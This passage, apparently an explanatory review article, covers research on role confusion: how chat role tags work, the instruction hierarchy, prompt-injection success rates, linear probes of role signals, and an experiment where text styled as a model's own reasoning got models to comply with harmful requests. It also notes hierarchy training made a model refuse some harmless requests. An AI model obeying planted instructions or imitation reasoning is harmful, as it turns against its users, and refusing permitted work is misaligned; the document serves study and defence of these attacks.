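# Role confusion in language models: how document text styled as user instructions can steer model behaviour

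## How a language model is told who is speaking

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants run on these models, as do agents, which can also use tools such as a web browser. The model's input combines text from the company that built the application, the person using it, web pages written by strangers, and the model's own earlier output. Software around the model labels each piece of text with its source, or role. Role confusion is a mismatch between that label and the role the model internally registers for the text. It matters mainly for security, because roles carry authority. If a sentence in a web page registers as something the user wrote, the model may follow it as an instruction. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) proposed that this mismatch explains a class of attacks, and they built instruments to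 measure it.

### One stream of tokens

When a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about composting, the agent decides to fetch the page, fetches it and writes a summary. The user's screen shows these steps in separate boxes, but the model receives a single string. It contains, in order, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's note that it should fetch the page, the fetch command and the full text of the page. The model then adds its summary to the end of the string, one piece at a time.

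Before the model computes anything, a program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The request might be six tokens long and the page several thousand. These tokens and what training has stored in the model's weights are the only information the model has. Deleting a turn from the string removes that exchange from the model's past, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, the essay that accompanies their paper.

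Role tags restore some of the structure that the screen shows. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of Meta's Llama 3 models as a typical case. One marker opens the whole text. Each message starts with a header, which consists of a start marker, the name of the role and an end marker. Another marker closes the turn. In the composting exchange, the request follows a header naming the user, and the page follows a header naming the tool. The software finishes by adding an open header for the assistant, which cues the model to write.

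These markers are special tokens, reserved entries in the vocabulary that ordinary text never produces. Suppose the marker that opens a user turn is number 100,001 (the numbers here are invented). The application's software inserts 100,001 directly into the model's input. An outsider who types the same characters into a chat box, or puts them in a web page, gets several ordinary tokens instead, perhaps 27, 882 and 29 for an opening bracket, a word and a closing bracket. The two look the same to a human reader, but the model receives different numbers. This protection depends on the provider's software converting the text correctly, and it does not restrict people who run a model on their own machine, since they control the whole input. Everyone else can imitate the tone, vocabulary and layout of a message, but the marker is the one sign of its source that they cannot forge.

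The tag also takes up only a handful of tokens at the start of a message, so a word two thousand tokens into the composting page has no label of its own. To treat that word as tool text, the model has to carry the information forward from the tag. Wang and colleagues suspect that the usual format does not mark the difference between roles strongly enough, and that models rely on other regularities in their training data instead.

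The system of roles developed piecemeal, and nobody planned it as a security boundary. As Ye and colleagues recount, people using GPT-3 in 2020 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts because the model might continue a bare question with another question. With ChatGPT in 2022, the typed labels became tags that software inserts and users cannot change. Developers added the tool role to return the results of simple function calls, and agents now receive nearly everything from the outside world through it. The role for private reasoning came with models that write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

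### What each role permits

Each role indicates how the model should treat the text inside it. System text contains the developer's rules and describes the available tools. User text is a request that the model should respond to, though it may be hostile. Assistant text is the model's own earlier output, which it should continue consistently. Chain-of-thought text is the model's own reasoning, and the model gives it unusual trust because it is supposed to act on the conclusions in its answer without deriving them again. Tool text is material for the task, so the composting page should affect what the summary contains but not what the agent does next.

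In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI turned these expectations into an explicit ranking and trained a model on it. They compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their ranking put system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool outputs.

The ranking applies only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the goals of the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. If a developer has set up a car-sales assistant, a customer's request for answers in Spanish is aligned. A request that the assistant become a gardening helper is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

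For aligned instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction the model encountered while browsing the web as misaligned. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted extraction of its system message 63% better. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to break a model's safety training) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests.

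The scheme has since become standard practice and grown more detailed. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and describes a set of training tasks simple enough for a short script to grade. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained on them resolved conflicts between developer and user correctly 95% of the time, up from 83%, though people liked its ordinary answers slightly less. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations of higher-level instructions as more serious than violations of lower-level ones.

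### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that gets a model to follow it as an instruction. For example, someone could add a sentence to the composting page telling any agent that reads it to do something the user never wanted. Wallace and colleagues call an injection indirect when it arrives through third-party content like this, and direct when the user supplies it. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the victim is the user, who may never look at the page.

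Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for indirect attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, citing a system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) updated in August 2026. Direct attacks on the largest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

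Results vary widely with the test and the system around the model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card, reported that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The higher rate is more informative about how the model handles roles, because it is closer to the model's behaviour on its own.

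A patient attacker can succeed even when each attempt has a low success rate. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success and attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty would succeed would be 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, because on some pages and tasks every attempt fails, while an attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than one who only repeats the same attempt.

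### Two ways to resist an injection

An agent may ignore the planted sentence in the composting page for either of two reasons, which Wang and colleagues distinguished for models specially trained against injections. The model may tell messages from different roles apart and respond accordingly, which Ye and colleagues call role perception. Or it may have learnt to respond in a certain way to certain patterns of words, wherever they appear, which Ye and colleagues call attack memorisation.

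Only role perception should carry over to attacks that were absent from the model's training. It relies on the tag, which the attacker cannot change, so a sentence planted in a tool message has no authority however it is phrased. Recognition of familiar attacks relies on wording, which the attacker controls, so a new phrasing can be unlike anything in the training data. A model that has learnt through such recognition to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will also do so when they come from its user, because they fit the same pattern.

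A third mechanism may also be possible. A model could consider whether an instruction serves the task at hand, which is close to what Wallace and colleagues mean by alignment, and refuse an odd request that doesn't. But the model can only judge this correctly if it knows what the user actually asked for, and it doesn't know that if it mistakes the planted sentence for part of the user's request.

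Ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that tracks roles from one that reacts to hostile wording. Wang and colleagues observe that hostile instructions appear only in the low-authority role in both training and testing, so both kinds of model get the same score. To separate the two, the researchers wrote system messages for assistants in ten fields, such as finance and law, each with a rule about when to refuse, and added user requests that should trigger the rule. They then added a sentence cancelling the rule, either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system message, where the developer has the right to cancel it.

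Before fine-tuning, a GPT-3.5 model refused 100% of the time when the cancellation of a rule came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the system. After fine-tuning on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The 99.2% proves little alone, because a system message that states a rule and then cancels it is odd, and refusing is a defensible reading of it. The comparison is harder to dismiss, because training meant to teach respect for roles reduced the difference in refusal rates from 26 percentage points to less than one.

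### Conflicting instructions and what behaviour leaves open

Two larger behavioural studies tested models that the researchers had not fine-tuned. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models everyday writing tasks with two conflicting formatting rules, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, then tested the same pair with the positions swapped. With 100 tasks, six pairs of rules and two arrangements, there were 1,200 basic cases.

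When given a single rule, the models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When given two, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, obeyed only the system's rule in 9.6% of cases on average, and the best, GPT-4o mini, did so in 45.8%. Adding to the system message that its rule must always be followed raised GPT-4o's rate to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the highest rate in the study.

Part of the explanation is that models follow some rules more readily than others, even when neither has priority. Geng and colleagues put both rules in the same user message, so that neither outranked the other, and computed a bias score, which is the rate of following the first rule minus the rate of following the second, divided by the sum of the two rates. A model that follows one rule in 60% of cases and the other in 20% scores (60 − 20) / (60 + 20) = 0.5, and many scores were larger than this. All six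 models preferred lower case to capitals and ten or more sentences to fewer than five. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favouring answers under 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B favouring answers over 300.

Favouritism alone cannot explain rates near 10%, though. A model that ignored roles and always followed its preferred rule would obey the system message about half the time, since each rule appears there in half the cases. The lower rates mean that the model often satisfied neither rule, or that the user message, which came later and also contained the task, influenced it more than the system message did.

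*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's score on a task with its score when a lower-ranked message contained a conflicting instruction. Its 3,538 examples also covered conversation history and tool outputs. GPT-4o fell from 91.9 to 70.0, Qwen-2 72B, the best open model, from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama 3.1 70B from 92.3 to 14.0. In most errors, the model followed only the lower-ranked instruction. The wording of the conflicting instruction also affected scores, although only its rank should have mattered. On a task of extracting words from a text, a stricter tone lowered the average score from 31.8 to 9.3. Adding a paragraph to the system message to explain the hierarchy brought no noticeable improvement.

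The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and hierarchy training has improved since, but such tests still can't show why a model obeys or resists a planted instruction. If the agent in the composting example obeys the planted sentence, it may have mistaken the sentence for the user's and followed the hierarchy correctly given that mistake, or it may have identified the sentence as part of a web page and obeyed anyway. If the agent ignores the sentence, the test likewise doesn't show which source the agent attributed it to.

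| | The planted sentence registers as tool text | The planted sentence registers as user text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys it | Right source, hierarchy not applied | Wrong source, hierarchy applied to it |
| The agent ignores it | Hierarchy applied, or a familiar attack recognised | A familiar attack recognised |

A model's output can show that it followed an instruction in a document, but not whether it correctly identified where the instruction came from. The remedy depends on which error occurred. If models identify sources correctly but disregard them, more training to obey the right source should help. If they misidentify the source, the same training teaches them to obey whoever best imitates the user.

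One result from Geng and colleagues hints that both failures occur. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned the contradiction in 20.3% of its answers, and in 37.7% of those it followed the user's rule instead of the system's. It had evidently detected a conflict in those cases, but its answers don't show whether it had also registered which rule ranked higher.

### Reading a role from inside the model

The missing column has to come from the model's internal computation. A language model processes its input in layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the model has computed about that token so far. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the word "compost" might have the hidden state (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) after the first layer and (0.9, −0.4, 0.7) after the second. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect injections from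 internal signals, the real lists have 2,048 numbers per token for a Qwen model and 2,816 for a Gemma model.

Each layer updates a token's hidden state with information from the tokens before it. The word "compost" starts with the same hidden state in the user's request and in the web page, but ends with a different one in each because different text and a different tag precede it. If the model keeps track of roles, these final hidden states should contain some trace of the role.

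A linear probe is a simple classifier used to look for such a trace. For each role, it has a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products to get a score for the role, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The standard conversion, called softmax, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, if the hidden state is (2, 1) and the weights are (1, 0) for the user role and (0, 1) for the tool role, the scores are 2 and 1, and the probability of the user role is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or about 0.73. Ye and colleagues call this probability the token's Userness. Its Toolness in this example is about 0.27.

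The researcher fits the probe's weights to tokens whose tags are known, and the choice of training text largely determines what the probe measures. A probe can show that information about the role is readable from the hidden states, but it cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on that information.

Researchers commonly judge how well a probe detects injections by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless pages score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports values from 0.631 to 0.822 for role probes on its two models. AUROC doesn't show what score should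 trigger an alarm. Because most inputs to a working agent are harmless, even a probe with a high AUROC can raise more false alarms than true ones.

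## Identical text in different tags: what role probes measure

In real conversations, the tag and the style of writing nearly always agree, which makes them flawed training data for a role probe even though every token already has a tag. Text in user tags consists largely of questions and requests, while text in reasoning tags reads like someone working through a problem. A probe could reach high accuracy on such data by recognising questions, without using anything the tag contributed to the hidden state. If it then gave high Userness to a question planted in a web page, it would be unclear whether the model had mistaken the question for user text or the probe was only detecting questions.

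Ye and colleagues avoided this by training the probes on text that belongs to no particular role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two collections of text for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text). They made five copies of each passage and put one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, which gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens per model.

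The essay by Ye and colleagues uses an advertisement for a beginners' barbecue class as its example. The word "barbecue" occurs in all five copies with the same advertisement around it, so any difference between its five hidden states must come from the tag. A rule for recognising questions or advertisements can't tell the copies apart, so it gives the same answer for all five and is right for only one.

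### From a hidden state to five probabilities

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It turns weighted sums into probabilities with softmax, as in the earlier two-role example, but also adds a constant *b* to each role's score. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub>, the probability of role *r* is

P(*r* | *h*<sub>t</sub>) = exp(*w*<sub>r</sub> · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>r</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*w*<sub>s</sub> · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>s</sub>),

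where *w*<sub>r</sub> · *h*<sub>t</sub> is the weighted sum for the role, exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x*, and the denominator runs over all the roles on offer. Userness(*t*) is P(user | *h*<sub>t</sub>), and CoTness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness follow in the same way. The fitting includes a penalty that discourages large weights. Ye and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by trying values from 0.0001 to 1,000. They fitted a separate probe at each layer, left out the tokens of the tags themselves, and took most of their reported figures from the middle layer.

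Suppose the weights give one token the scores in the second column below (the numbers are invented).

| Role | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1.0 | 2.72 | 8.3% |
| User | 3.0 | 20.09 | 61.2% |
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 1.65 | 5.0% |
| Assistant | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| Tool | 2.0 | 7.39 | 22.5% |

The third column adds up to 32.84, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A Userness of 61% therefore means that the hidden state fits the user role better than the alternatives, not that it closely resembles the hidden states of user-tagged text in the training set. Userness also depends on which roles the probe includes. If the probe had only user, assistant and tool, the same three scores would give a Userness of 20.09 / 28.47, or about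 71%.

### Closing off shortcuts

Chat formats differ, and some need several markers to open one role, so Ye and colleagues defined a tag as the full sequence of tokens that a model's format requires to start or end a role. Many reasoning models also nest the reasoning block inside the assistant's turn, so the final answer always follows a reasoning block that has just closed. If that block were empty in every assistant-tagged copy of a passage, a probe could identify assistant text by its distance from the reasoning marker.

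The researchers filled the block with random text of varying length and discarded the filler's hidden states. But the filler also pushed the assistant copy further along in the input, and hidden states carry information about position. So they put matching filler at the start of the other roles' copies, before the tag.

Such precautions matter because probes easily learn accidental patterns in their data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites two examples from probes for malicious text. In one, the probes relied on which dataset a text came from, and they did much worse on a dataset left out of training. In the other, the text's length, position and appearance could explain a probe's high score.

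A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model's hidden states and how much from the probe's own learning. They assigned a random label to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

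A linear probe labelled parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, with 97.2% accuracy. It scored 71.2% on a control task with random labels, giving a selectivity, or gap between the two scores, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe memorised less, though 71.2% on random labels is still a good deal of memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have used spurious features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that random labels make an unnatural task, on which the best possible model is a pure memoriser.

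Ye and colleagues' design largely removes this danger. Every word appears equally often under every tag, so memorising words cannot help the probe identify roles. It is still uncertain how the probe behaves on text unlike its training passages, so the researchers set two conditions for accepting a probe. It had to be accurate on neutral passages kept out of training, and it had to identify roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data. A probe that met only the first condition had probably learned some regularity of the artificial data. They report that all the probes they went on to use met both.

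The second condition cannot distinguish a probe that responds to the tag from one that responds to the style. Both pass in a correctly tagged conversation, because the tag and the style agree. Telling them apart requires a conversation in which the tags are missing or wrong.

### The gardening conversation

For a first test of this kind, Ye and colleagues had a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. The user, a beginner, asks how much water and light tomatoes need, then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each answer, the model writes a few lines of reasoning in clipped sentences about what the user wants and how long the reply should be.

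The researchers ran the same words through the model in three versions, one with the correct tags, one with no role tags, and one with the whole conversation inside a single pair of user tags. They scored every token and averaged the scores by the text's original role.

| Original role of the text | Score measured | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
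| User | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, user text averaged 3% CoTness and assistant text 5%, so the probe separated the roles well even though it had not been trained on conversations. Removing the tags hardly changed the scores. (The paper's appendix gives the CoTness of the untagged reasoning as 82%, not 83%.) In the third version, the reasoning was tagged as user text, yet its Userness was only 2%, and that of the assistant's answers was 1%.

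Ye and colleagues attribute this to style. Reasoning text has typical patterns, such as opening with a remark about what the user wants, and they argue that these patterns affect the hidden states in the same way as a reasoning tag. They use "style" loosely, and note that other cues an attacker can control, including a text's position and plain statements about its source, can have similar effects.

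The order of the passages in the gardening conversation is another cue. They follow the usual sequence of question, reasoning and answer. Each hidden state depends on all the preceding text, so the model could identify a passage as reasoning partly because it follows a question. The experiment shows that something other than the tag determines the score, but it does not separate the effects of a passage's wording and its position.

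The result also comes from one conversation with one model, which had written the reasoning and the answers itself. Tokens from one conversation are not independent observations, so the smooth averages are weak evidence about other conversations.

### Four models and 200 conversations

The larger test covered four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues sampled 200 conversations from OpenAssistant and ToxicChat, two collections of exchanges between people and chatbots. They kept the human messages and had each model write new replies, so that the assistant text was in that model's own style. The conversations had one or two turns.

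One experiment compared the correct tags with a version in which the entire conversation sat inside tool tags. This imitates an agent fetching a web page that contains text that sounds like a request. If the tags determined how the model internally reads the text, moving the human messages into tool tags should lower their Userness to about zero and raise their Toolness to about 100%.

| Text and model | Score for the original role, correct tags | Same score, tool tags | Toolness, correct tags | Toolness, tool tags |
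|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text, gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| User text, gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| User text, Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| User text, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |
| Assistant text, gpt-oss-20b | 96.8% | 85.1% | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Assistant text, gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Assistant text, Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.8% | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
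| Assistant text, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 7.2% |

User text in tool tags kept a Userness of 76 to 88%, and its Toolness stayed below 20% in every model. Assistant text scored even higher on its original role, with an Assistantness of 85 to 98%. Perhaps each model's own prose is more uniform than the writing of many people, which would make it easier to recognise without a tag.

Each mistagged conversation was one text inside one tag, like the probe's training copies, so an unfamiliar arrangement of tags cannot explain the low Toolness. This layout also makes the test less like a real attack, in which a sentence or two sits inside a long page and a genuine user message comes earlier in the input.

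Changing the tag on user text in the gardening conversation raised its Toolness in all four models, so Ye and colleagues' statement that the tag is ignored is too strong. Ratios show the size of the effect better than percentages do. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio of average Userness to average Toolness was about 20 to 1 with the correct tag (83.6 / 4.1) and about 4 to 1 with the tool tag (75.7 / 19.5). For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from about 23 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The tool tag shifted the ratio towards the tool role by a factor of between two and six in these two models, but the other cues in the text favoured the user role by more.

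These are ratios of averages, so they don't show how scores vary across tokens. A mean Userness of 76% could come from every token scoring 76%, or from three quarters of the tokens scoring nearly 100% and the rest nearly zero. The second pattern would matter for security if the low-scoring tokens contained the command.

### The pattern across layers

Probing a single layer might be misleading. A model could infer the role from style in early layers and correct it in later ones, once information from the tag had reached words far after it. The scores for correctly tagged and mistagged text would then start close together and move apart across layers.

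Ye and colleagues found no such correction in any of the four models. The Userness and Assistantness of mistagged text closely tracked the values for correctly tagged text through the layers. Values for untagged text often fell between the two, which fits their description of the tag as a weak offset added to a stronger effect of style. However, each layer has its own separately fitted probe, so a rise or fall from one layer to the next may reflect a change in the probe as well as a change in the model.

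The researchers treat the untagged version as an important check. They argue that a probe trained only to tell tags apart should do no better than chance on untagged text, and they put chance at about 33%. That figure corresponds to three roles, while the full design has five. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, though. The probe never saw untagged text in training, and it can give a confident answer for an unfamiliar hidden state just as easily as an even split.

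The confident answers were right, which counts in the probes' favour. In four models from three developers, human messages scored high on Userness and the models' replies scored high on Assistantness. An arbitrary reaction to unfamiliar text might well have assigned everything to a single role. The way a text is written must therefore be related to the directions in which tags move the hidden states.

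### One feature or two that overlap

In the essay, Ye and colleagues argue from this relation that the model has a single feature meaning "this is my reasoning", which either the tag or the style can activate, rather than separate features for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. In notes to both the paper and the essay, they state the claim more cautiously, saying that the tag and the style project onto the same or overlapping linear directions.

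One reader on LessWrong initially rejected even the cautious version of the claim. The reader assumed that the probes had been trained on ordinary labelled conversations and would therefore detect text written the way an assistant writes. The reader suggested training them on the same text in different tags instead. Another reader replied that the researchers had done this. The first reader then withdrew the objection and found the result even more surprising.

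The comment was withdrawn, but it also made a distinction that still holds. A model might wrongly register a passage as inside reasoning tags, or it might register the tags correctly but also use other evidence to decide what counts as reasoning. The reader thought the two failures would probably need different changes in training.

Overlap along one direction is not enough to tell which of these is happening, as a small invented example shows. In the example, hidden states have only two numbers. On neutral text, a user tag sets both numbers to 1 and a tool tag sets both to −1. Either number alone identifies the tag, but the penalty on large weights makes the probe rely on both equally. Its user score is the sum of the two numbers, and its tool score is zero. Neutral text then has a Userness of *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 88%, in user tags and 12% in tool tags.

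Suppose that writing like a user adds 3 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. User-style text in tool tags then has the hidden state (2, −1). Its user score is 1 and its Userness is *e* / (*e* + 1), or 73%, so the probe classifies the text as the user's. A probe that used only the second number would get the source right every time, but training did not favor that number because style never varied independently of the tag in the training data.

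The design that removes style as a shortcut during training also prevents the probe from learning to disregard style. The paper concludes that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the space of possible hidden states. The experiments support the narrower claim that style usually outweighs the tag along the directions that best separate tags on neutral text. Other directions may preserve the tag intact, and whether the model uses them is a separate question.

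*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a more robust signal can exist. The study varied role and surface form independently. The same command, such as adding 24 and 76, appeared either in a request the model was asked to execute or in a note it was asked to summarise, with or without quotation marks. Combining 60 commands, six sets of paraphrases, two roles and two formats gave 1,440 prompts per model.

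The hardest test reversed the association between role and format, so that a probe that had learnt to rely on quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, close to chance.

Yu and colleagues, however, use "role" in a different sense. Both of their conditions were user messages, but they varied whether the user had authorised the command or supplied it as material. The wording around the command conveyed this difference, whereas the experiments on role tags relied on the markers to convey the role. Quotation marks are also a much weaker cue than an entire writing style. The study shows that hidden states can preserve a difference in authority when the format changes, but not that they preserve the tag when the style contradicts it.

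A replication of the tag experiments gives another reason for caution about identity. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them), rebuilt the probes for gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction as the originals. Mogford then compared the hidden states of reasoning-style text with those of the same argument in plainer language. About 95% of the difference lay outside the directions that the role probe measures.

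That is compatible with a shared feature. Rewording a passage changes its vocabulary, rhythm and grammar, and a model presumably represents all of these, so most of the difference would lie outside the role directions either way. But a change of style then has many effects the probe cannot detect, and any of them might influence what the model does next.

In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors called the directions that the probes find "downstream measurements of the internal role feature", rather than the vector that causes the model's behaviour. On this view, a probe can measure the role feature accurately even if the direction it finds doesn't cause the behaviour. The author maintained that role confusion causes prompt injection, but that claim needs evidence beyond the probe's readings.

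### How far the readings carry

The same caution applies to probes in general. A property that a probe can read from a model's hidden states need not affect the model's output, so some studies remove the property and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these studies, along with work that weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe assumes roles correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. If a model stored roles in a more complex form, a linear probe would detect only part of the information. They respond that several lines of evidence agree. Real tags, imitations of style and plain statements about who is speaking all move the probe's scores in the expected way, and the scores predict whether attacks succeed.

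The readings also depend on how the probe is built. Mogford's figures for reasoning-style text were about 87% at layer 8 and about 67% at layer 12, the layer Mogford took to match the paper's. In the same discussion, another researcher who was replicating the paper called details such as the dataset finicky.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found similar sensitivity when they rebuilt the role-probe recipe for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B to catch injections. They tried more than 120 versions for each model, varying the layer, the set of roles and the penalty. The best version for Qwen used one late layer and three roles, while the best for Gemma combined all the layers and used every role. Their penalty settings differed by a factor of 100,000.

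They described the original probes as an inconsistent tool for interpretation and trained their own on whole conversations instead of single messages. This plausibly matters because each sequence in the original training data contains text from just one role, apart from filler. A signal that meant only "a tool tag appeared somewhere earlier" would label every tool copy correctly, but would be little use in a conversation where user, assistant and tool text alternate. The second validity check guards against the worst cases, since a probe that relied wholly on such a signal would fail on real conversations.

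The range of models is also narrow. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and left larger models to future work. Probing requires access to hidden states, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't give to outsiders.

The evidence is weakest for reasoning text. According to the essay, every model Ye and colleagues tested had a strong linear separation between user and assistant text, but fewer had one for reasoning, so the four-model comparison reports only user and assistant text. The CoTness figures from the gardening conversation come from gpt-oss-20b, which separated all the roles especially well and in which reasoning was easiest to measure. A probe might fail to isolate the same signal in another model, even if that model confuses roles just as badly.

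## Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Models place unusual trust in their own reasoning, so mistaking other text for it should matter more than other mistakes about a text's source. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding text that imitated a model's reasoning to user messages containing requests that models normally refuse. Average compliance across six models from late 2025 rose from near zero to about 60%.

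That figure alone doesn't show that the style was responsible. The added text also included an argument for complying, which might have caused the model to comply.

### One argument in two styles

To separate the effect of the argument from that of the style, Ye and colleagues had a second language model reword each text, keeping its argument but removing the writing habits typical of the target model's reasoning. They call this destyling. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and a judge model counted an attempt as a success only if the reply supplied the requested content. If the argument caused the successes, the reworded texts should have succeeded about as often as the originals.

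They did not. Destyling cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, and the rate fell in all six models.

The role probe scores for gpt-oss-20b changed in the same direction. The imitations averaged 79% CoTness and 3% Userness, although they were inside user tags. Their destyled versions averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness. The model's genuine reasoning, which had the correct tag, averaged only 68% CoTness.

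The imitations scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning. In their essay, Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the imitations contain the typical habits of that reasoning more densely. Genuine reasoning also has stretches that restate the request or draft the answer, which may lower its average. CoTness was low at the start of an imitation and climbed over the following tokens, while in the destyled versions it stayed below the level of genuine reasoning. A tool tag was no more effective than a user tag at preventing the confusion. In 100 trials with an agent, similar text inside tool output averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness.

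The researchers then changed one aspect of style at a time. Changing sentence form lowered both CoTness and the success rate far more than changing pronouns did. The two measures tended to fall together, though two of the partial rewordings had the same success rate despite differing by five points in CoTness.

The order of these effects is more reliable than their exact sizes, because some figures differ within the paper. Fully destyled text has a CoTness of 20% in the table of partial rewordings but 29% in the rest of the paper. The starting success rate for gpt-oss-20b is 61% in that table but above 80% in the main experiment.

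If the rewording model kept the argument intact, the twins are good evidence that the style of the text mattered more than its argument. They are weaker evidence about why style mattered, since rewording can affect the reply for reasons unrelated to the role the model assigns to the text. For instance, plain wording might make it easier for a model to detect an attempt to persuade it.

### Predicting compliance before the reply

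If role confusion leads to compliance, CoTness should predict which attempts succeed. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the added text in 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, one styled and one destyled for each of the 313 requests. When they grouped the attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

The researchers measured CoTness from the input alone, before the model began its reply, so compliance cannot have caused the high CoTness. The gradient also shows that the probe detects something related to behaviour, even though it was trained on neutral web text with no attacks.

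But much of the gradient may come from pooling the styled and destyled texts. Suppose that styled texts succeed 85% of the time and destyled texts 10%, and that CoTness makes no difference among texts of the same style. These numbers are invented, though 85% is plausible for this model. Styled texts have higher CoTness on average, so they fill the top groups, and destyled texts fill the bottom ones.

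| Make-up of the group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All destyled | 10% |
| Half destyled, half styled | 47.5% |
| All styled | 85% |

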